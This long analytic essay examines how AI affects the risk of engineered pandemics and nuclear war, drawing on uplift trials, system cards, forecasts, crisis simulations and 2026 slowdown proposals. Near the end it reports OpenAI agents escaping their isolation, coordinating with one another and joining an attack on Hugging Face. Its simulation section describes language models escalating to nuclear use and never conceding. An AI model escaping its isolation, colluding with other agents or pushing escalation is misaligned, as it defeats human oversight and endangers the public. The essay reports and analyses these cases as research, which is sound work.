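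The trial had only nine successes in total, so it is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

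The results for separate parts of the work suggest that AI helped a little. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The same analysis gives only a 1.3-fold gain for the whole core sequence, so the gain does not compound from task to task.

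The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may have lacked the knowledge to notice. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND also found frequent bad advice in the participants' conversations with the models, and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Better models could remove the bad advice fairly quickly but might do less about the lack of skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

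The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and more limited in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they tested the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

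### What developers report about newer models

Newer models do very well on written tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why virology experiments go wrong and how to fix them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts scored an average of 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models on their own between 55% and 61%. The novices may have scored lower than the models alone because they used older models, but they probably also failed to make full use of the AI's help.

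Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model applies two thresholds. A model passes the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It passes the second if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed the first threshold as a precaution, and judges, with some uncertainty, that it has not passed the second.

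Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a task of designing RNA sequences, it matched the best of 57 skilled people. But biologists who worked with it on realistic plans gave it a median rating of only 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody rated it equal to a world-leading expert. It rarely had new ideas, sometimes presented guesses as facts, and made errors of up to a factor of ten. Experienced users tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them into their plans.

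If using the models well still takes expertise, capable groups may benefit before beginners do. In June, Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5* that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This doesn't contradict the trial, which tested beginners doing laboratory work, whereas Anthropic's tests mostly measure answers, designs and plans. Nobody has published a comparable trial using 2026 models.

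Anthropic's finding also depends on how it defines the second threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company changed the wording from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A model that significantly helps capable attackers can therefore still fall below the new threshold. In an outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR asks Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and arrange independent assessments of the risk.

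Safeguards have also improved. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model refuses adversarial requests for dangerous help, including with biology, more often than earlier models did. The comparison favours the new model because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat the earlier ones. But half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so familiarity with the attacks does not fully explain the improvement. None of these controls would restrain someone running a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

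### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

The developers' tests measure what AI can do, but the hazard also depends on how many people would try to cause an epidemic and whether they would succeed. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The question covered that single year, under different assumptions:

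| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The first figure includes whatever AI progress the experts expected by 2028, so it is not a forecast for a world without AI. The experts gave the 0.4% figure, with safeguards, and the 1.25% figure for the same scenario, so 0.4% should be compared with 1.25% rather than 1.5%. On these figures, safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the increase. They include keeping models closed, protecting them against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and legally requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

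Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but tests with SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, this raises the forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the laboratory trial and the risk of an outbreak in 2028. The median forecast was still 0.3%, even though they also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The people surveyed were different, so the comparison is rough, but the test score seems to have been a weaker sign of danger than the first group had supposed.

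The forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast of an outbreak fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast of an outbreak then rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled the forecast risk. It is plausible that risk would rise less than laboratory success, because an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and a way to release the pathogen without being caught. Forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and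 11% in 2030. There is little reason to rely on these figures, because forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated how well it would do in the laboratory.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines historical cases with expert estimates. In its central scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps significantly with the operational side of an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about two million deaths per epidemic (10,000 divided by the added 0.5 percentage points).

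In all these estimates, more capable AI raises the risk, by a factor of two to six in the scenarios above. They all depend on judgement, because no one has yet caused an AI-assisted epidemic and so there is no data for estimating a rate.

### What AI has done for defence

Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to help design complete virus genomes. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. Viruses like these might eventually treat infections that antibiotics can't, but going from killing bacteria in a laboratory to curing patients would take much more work.

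The result also shows how quickly assessments of the danger can become outdated. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, a 2025 report by the US National Academies found that no available AI tool could design a completely new virus. AI has now helped design new viruses that attack bacteria, but these are much simpler than the viruses that cause human pandemics, so the report's finding may still hold for human pathogens.

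In a test described in Anthropic's system card, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan, with the help of an AI model, how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Independent graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists, and seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. The test measured a gain in planning, but the teams did not grow any resistant plants.

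The evidence on using AI to detect new pathogens is weaker. Homeland Security Newswire mentions Radical Numerics, a start-up that says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, but this is the company's claim about its own product. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and prevent misuse, has £100 million in government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is too new to have shown any effect on risk.

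DNA screening is one of the few defences that could stop an attack before it begins. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. AI has exposed a weakness in this system. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, cites a Microsoft-led study in which AI tools designed variants of dangerous proteins that the screening software could miss. It is much better for researchers to find such a weakness before an attacker does, because companies can then update their software.

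Better screening software is of little use if an attacker can buy synthetic DNA from a company that does not screen orders. The Scientist's opinion article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that governments must make screening compulsory as well as improve it. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials made the same demand in a June 2026 letter, described in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Homeland Security Newswire reports that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts have cautiously praised. Getting all companies to screen depends more on legislation and enforcement than on progress in AI.

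### The steps that AI does not shorten

Design can be a small part of the time it takes to protect people with a vaccine. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine within days after the virus's genome was published. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after trials in tens of thousands of people, and many poorer countries waited much longer for supplies. Better AI could hardly have shortened the design stage, but it might help more with a pathogen for which nobody knows what a vaccine should target.

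Suppose a vaccine takes one month to find and another ten to test and produce. If AI made the first step instant, the vaccine would arrive only 9% sooner. AI could help choose trial sites or run a factory more efficiently, but researchers must still wait to see whether volunteers develop immunity or suffer side effects. Manufacturers also need equipment and raw materials, and health workers have to deliver the doses to people willing to take them.

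Earlier detection could save more lives, because an epidemic's growth rate is highest before people respond to it. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak ten days sooner means only a quarter as many people have been infected when the response begins. But AI can't analyse samples that no one has collected, so earlier detection requires clinics, laboratories and wastewater monitoring where outbreaks begin.

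Attackers face physical obstacles too. The National Academies report describes producing AI-designed biological agents as a significant barrier. But an attacker needs to make only a small quantity of one working pathogen and doesn't have to test it for safety, while defenders may have to protect billions of people.

### A hazard that rises and then falls

If attackers benefit from AI first, the yearly risk will rise when the dangerous capability arrives and fall once the defences are working. The length of the high-risk period matters as much as the level the risk eventually falls to.

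Let λ₀ be the yearly rate of large human-caused epidemics before the capability arrives, λ_h the rate while defences lag behind, and λ_d the lower rate once they work. If the gap lasts G years, the later benefit takes this many further years to make up for the extra epidemics expected during the gap:

G × (λ_h − λ₀)/(λ₀ − λ_d)

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures suggest 0.3% for λ₀ and, during the gap, either 1.25% without safeguards or 0.4% with them. No one has estimated λ_d, so suppose it is 0.1%:

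| Length of the gap | Years to make up for it, without safeguards | Years to make up for it, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9.5 | 1 |
| 5 years | 24 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 48 | 5 |

The formula also shows when faster AI reduces the number of epidemics expected in the long run. If AI brings forward the dangerous capability by two years but not the defences, the world spends two more years at 1.25% instead of 0.3%, which adds 1.9 percentage points to the cumulative hazard. If the defences also arrive two years sooner, the time spent at 1.25% stays the same and the lower rate begins earlier, which lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.4 points.

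To break even, the defences must come forward by at least this fraction of the time by which the danger comes forward:

(λ_h − λ₀)/(λ_h − λ_d)

On these figures, the fraction is 83% without safeguards and 33% with them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for faster technology therefore applies to pandemics only if slow physical defences, such as vaccine factories and monitoring, speed up almost as much as the dangerous capability does, or if effective safeguards are in place from the start. Faster progress in AI models alone is unlikely to speed up these defences enough.

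A RAND strategy described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reaches a similar practical conclusion. It recommends nine kinds of protection, because controls that stop a lone attacker may not stop a state or a well-funded group. For example, DNA suppliers and AI companies that shared their records could recognise a suspicious pattern that one supplier might miss in a single order. The strategy calls for investment now, because waiting until advanced threats are undeniable would be too late. A government could fund most of these measures without waiting for more powerful AI.

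### From epidemics to extinction

None of these epidemic rates can go directly into the formula for total existential risk. More than 99.99% of humanity would survive an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, and two million deaths would amount to about one person in 4,000. Such epidemics are closer to the mega-virus in Martin and Pindyck's calculation than to extinction.

The rate of existential catastrophe from pandemics is the rate of large epidemics multiplied by the share that end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Suppose AI raises the yearly epidemic rate from 0.3% to 1.5%. If one in a thousand of the additional epidemics were existential, AI would add about 0.001% a year to existential risk. If one in twenty were, it would add 0.06% a year, twice the pandemic hazard implied by Toby Ord's estimate.

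Forecasters disagree about how likely a catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen is to end in extinction. Williams reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause a global catastrophe this century, 80 times that group's median for extinction. The median among biorisk experts was 3%, only three times their median for extinction. Yet the experts expected fewer bioweapon attacks with at least 100,000 deaths by 2050 than the superforecasters did. They could expect fewer large attacks and still see a much greater danger of extinction if they thought the worst attacks would be far deadlier.

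AI may also change which kinds of epidemic are likely. Helping novices copy known pathogens would mainly add epidemics of a familiar kind, which people have some experience of controlling. AI might add fewer epidemics by helping experts design new pathogens, but some of those could be far more dangerous. Helping experts therefore matters more for existential risk, but the laboratory trial and the epidemic forecasts provide little evidence about it. Anthropic's second threshold is more relevant, but it concerns what a model can do, not how often someone would use it to cause an existential catastrophe.

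## Nuclear war: how AI raises and lowers the risk

Nuclear weapons have posed a state risk since 1945, so AI can only raise or lower an existing danger. In the largest survey of specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Spread evenly over the twenty years, these estimates give baseline hazard rates of about 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

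Earlier surveys asked about different events:

| Year of survey | Event | Who answered | Median | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 11 experts | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12 experts | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022 | The same | 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.05% |
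| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people by 2045 | 110 experts | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024 | The same | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |

Superforecasters in 2022 gave a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, the same yearly rate as superforecasters in 2024 gave one that kills 10 million. Both estimates can be right only if nearly every nuclear war that kills 10 million people goes on to kill 800 million, so they are very rough.

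The 2024 figures also predate setbacks in arms control, so a survey today might well give higher ones. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*.

The 2024 survey is more useful for showing what would change the risk. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, from 5% to 10%. On those figures, half of the total risk comes from scenarios in which China invades, and ruling out an invasion would lower the total to about 3.3%. There seems to be no comparable estimate for the effect of advanced AI.

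### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to hit back after one. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles make this possible because they can survive an attack by staying hidden. AI could make them easier to find by combining satellite images, radar and underwater sensor readings faster than human analysts can. In the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI*, two former American arms-control officials discuss whether AI might one day make submarines detectable throughout the oceans.

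Suppose a country has 50 hidden launchers and an attacker can locate each one with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 95%, the chance of finding all 50 at once is only 8%. At 99% it is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. Tracking could therefore improve for years before it suddenly makes a disarming strike possible.

This may be why the median forecaster in the 2024 survey did not change their risk estimate when asked to assume that missile submarines had become easier to detect. The estimate might have changed if the assumption had been that an enemy could follow the submarines continuously.

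Better tracking threatens small arsenals most. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. A country that doubts its launchers would survive an attack can build more of them. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying all of them falls from 61% with 50 launchers to 37% with 100. The country can also prepare to fire as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. This protects its missiles however good the tracking is, but makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

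### Warning systems and the time to decide

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could improve how such systems process, verify and present information. A system that compared data from several kinds of sensor might have caught the error before it reached an officer.

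Little public evidence shows that AI makes nuclear warning more reliable, and such evidence would be hard to get because developers have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. They can train and test a system only on test launches, exercises and simulations, so a model could do very well in testing and still fail on something unfamiliar.

More accurate warning also helps only if leaders don't come to trust it too much. Let f be the yearly rate of serious false alarms and r the chance that leaders launch in response to one. The hazard rate of a mistaken war is then:

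λ = f × r

If the rate of false alarms (f) is 5% a year and the chance that leaders launch in response to one (r) is 0.5%, the hazard is 0.025% a year, a tenth of the experts' baseline. If AI cuts false alarms by nine tenths, to 0.5% a year, the hazard also falls by nine tenths as long as leaders respond as before. But it rises if they become more than ten times as likely to launch in response to a false alarm. They would have some reason to take alarms more seriously, because each alarm would be more likely to be genuine. If real attacks occurred at a rate of 0.1% a year and the system always detected them, the chance that an alarm was genuine would rise from 2% to 17%.

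Software that interprets data faster could give leaders more time to think, which matters because a land-based missile takes only about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. But armed forces may use the same speed to plan and strike faster, which would leave the other side less time. Daryl Kimball makes this argument in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech warning that speed may endanger human oversight of both decisions and the plans behind them.

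It is unclear how much nuclear forces already rely on AI. In March 2026, the commander of American nuclear forces said AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting large amounts of data (quoted in Kimball). Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work. The accounts are compatible, because a command can use AI throughout its analysis without letting it recommend a launch.

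Attacks on computer networks could leave governments even less time to decide. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the government under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the interference or the system had malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or come under someone else's control.

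### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders may also ask AI for advice. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied how language models reason in a crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

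On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident. The opponent could not tell that the change was unintended.

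At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use by the model | Games with a strategic nuclear threat or worse | Games in which the model reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
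| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a less extreme choice. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and failed to predict the change.

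These percentages do not estimate how likely nuclear war would be if governments used AI. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial, with fictional states and game-like conditions for winning. The instructions described one side's leader as having a high tolerance for risk, and in some games included a warning to a model that its opportunity might not come again. No lives were at stake, and Payne had no human players for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from the game itself. He does cite an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

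The sample is also small. GPT-5.2 played only five games without a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in one of them. The figure is 17% rather than 20% because its game against itself is counted twice, once for each side. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate. All three models are also behind the current generation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

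The simulations are better evidence about how to test an AI adviser. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in exercises without a deadline would have thought it cautious, but a real crisis is likely to have a deadline. The lack of concessions is also worrying. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American ones from Turkey. An adviser that never proposed such a bargain could make a crisis harder to end.

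### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A government may fear that a rival's superintelligence would leave it defenceless, and attack while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. States can already sabotage AI projects, for example through cyberattacks. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project, which gives it a reason not to try.

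They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks, and that careful management could make it stable. They contrast it with calls for one country to seize a monopoly on superintelligence.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state would attack to prevent something that has not yet happened, so it must judge how close its rival is to a decisive lead. It could misjudge how close the rival is, or the rival could wrongly believe it was safe to continue its AI project.

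A simple calculation shows how dangerous the incentive could be. Suppose a government believes that its rival's project will destroy it with probability q, that sabotage would stop the project with probability s, and that sabotage would start a nuclear war with probability w. If it regards both outcomes as equally bad, it prefers sabotage when:

w < sq/[1 − (1 − s)q]

With q at 30% and s at 50%, it would accept up to about an 18% risk of nuclear war. Even an attack with a 5% risk of nuclear catastrophe would add as much danger as the experts in the 2024 survey expected from all causes over two decades.

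*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours cooperation over a race, accepts that deterrence through mutual threats could slow both sides and prevent a race. It objects that deterrence would probably delay advanced AI without stopping it permanently, and that it risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

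Attacks on Iran's nuclear programme are a partial precedent for attacks on a rival's AI project. The Stuxnet computer virus, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges but only delayed the programme, and in 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but China and the United States could, so attacking an AI project in either country would be much more dangerous. The threat of retaliation could deter such an attack, but if it didn't, the result could be catastrophic.

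### Verification, communication and negotiation

AI could help inspectors check an arms-control treaty, for example by counting launchers in satellite images or noticing unusual activity at a weapons factory. For now they have little to check. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China might voluntarily keep to the expired treaty's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but without formal verification. Governments would still have to agree to a verification system, even with better software.

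A system that counts launchers for inspectors could also find them for an attacker. An inspector can work with last month's images, but an attacker needs to know where every launcher is now. States might therefore accept monitoring if the results were released after a delay, although each state would have to trust that nobody else saw them sooner.

The evidence for crisis communication is better, but it is not about AI. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought that a secure network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, but gave it only a 15% chance of being adopted. The median superforecaster's estimates were 15% and 10%. Russia and the United States already run centres for exchanging urgent messages. On 11 September 2001, messages sent through them reassured the Kremlin that America's defensive measures were not aimed at Russia. Jiang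 proposes a military hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents.

AI could quickly translate messages sent over a crisis hotline or compare a rival's explanation with sensor data. It could also produce convincing forgeries, so the hotline would need a reliable way to prove who was speaking. Most of a hotline's benefit comes from having the connection and answering it, which governments can arrange without AI.

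In negotiations, AI might find compromises that people missed. Payne cites earlier work in which AI negotiated impressively in the strategy game Diplomacy but was prone to deception. His own results give little reason to let a model conduct a crisis negotiation. He sees more promise in using models to rehearse crises or look for weaknesses in a proposed agreement, provided that researchers first compare the models' behaviour with that of people.

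### What governments have agreed on human control

By May 2024, the United States, Britain and France had committed to human control of nuclear weapons. That month, an American official asked Russia and China to do the same, Al-Bawaba News reported. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* called this the first step of its kind between the two countries.

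In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those opposed. Three of these governments had already promised to keep humans in control of the launch decision, but the resolution also covers the systems that inform and transmit that decision.

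India endorsed human control over the decision in October 2026 (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). On 19 November, President Trump and Xi went further than the 2024 statement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese account included only the vaguer principle that AI should remain under human control.

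Trump, Xi and Putin also declared that day that nuclear war must never be fought, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not binding (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Two weeks later, at a meeting that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on those states to ensure human control (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*, 2026).

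The principle of human control has wide support, but it rests on political statements, with no inspections or agreed definition. Jiang warns that the United States and China could use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. A president with four minutes to approve a launch, relying on a warning and a list of options prepared by AI, would still formally be in control. Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, says in ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) that AI is entering so many areas, including early warning, that it is hard to tell when people lose control.

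### Competition and the length of the race

Whether AI can track submarines or recognise a false alarm depends mainly on its capability, so slower progress would postpone both the danger and the benefit. The pressure to decide quickly, rely on systems before testing them properly or sabotage a rival depends much more on competition between states, and better AI will not remove it. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" in the AI race, which he treats as a separate matter from human control. A promise to keep people involved does not reduce a rival's fear of falling permanently behind.

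Slowing the AI race could prolong the most dangerous period if the race remained competitive. A lead of six months at full speed would last twelve months at half speed. The side that is behind would have twice as long to attack before its rival finishes, though both governments would also have twice as long to negotiate.

Suppose AI rivalry raises the hazard rate of nuclear catastrophe from 0.25% to 1% a year while the race lasts. A five-year race then adds 0.0375 to the cumulative risk, and a ten-year race adds 0.075. The slower race would add no more risk than the faster one only if it at least halved the extra hazard, for instance because the two sides could monitor each other's projects.

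The effect on existential risk is much smaller, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild. The experts' 2022 forecasts imply that about one in fifteen nuclear wars that killed a tenth of humanity would end in extinction. That share is surely too high for wars that killed at least 10 million people, but even if it applied to all of them, the five extra years would add only about 0.25 percentage points of extinction risk. A slowdown that lowered the transition risk p by more than that would still reduce total existential risk, but it would also raise the risk of a war that killed at least 10 million people by nearly four percentage points.

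## The slowdown proposed in 2026: would a year or two lower total risk?

In September 2026, the head of a leading AI company wrote that "an extra year or two" of safety work could greatly reduce the danger from advanced AI. The timing rule offers a way to test this by showing how much safer AI would have to become in two years to offset two more years of exposure to pandemics, nuclear weapons and other dangers.

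### What the July letter and the September essay asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. The number of signatories later reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes their request as preparation for future coordination; they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

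Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. He was also alarmed by an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate in July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

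Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators could publish their findings without the company's editorial control, Infobae reports in *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require an antitrust exemption. Third, democratic governments would negotiate with China and other authoritarian states. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, and he was not asking companies to stop training models.

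### Who agreed and who refused

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

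The two governments have agreed on much less than Amodei wanted. In late September, Trump and Xi decided to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two sides would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

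When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety. Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, and the two countries had not yet settled the details of the incident channel (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). They also still disagreed about AI chips and export controls (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their agreement to keep people involved in military decisions does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

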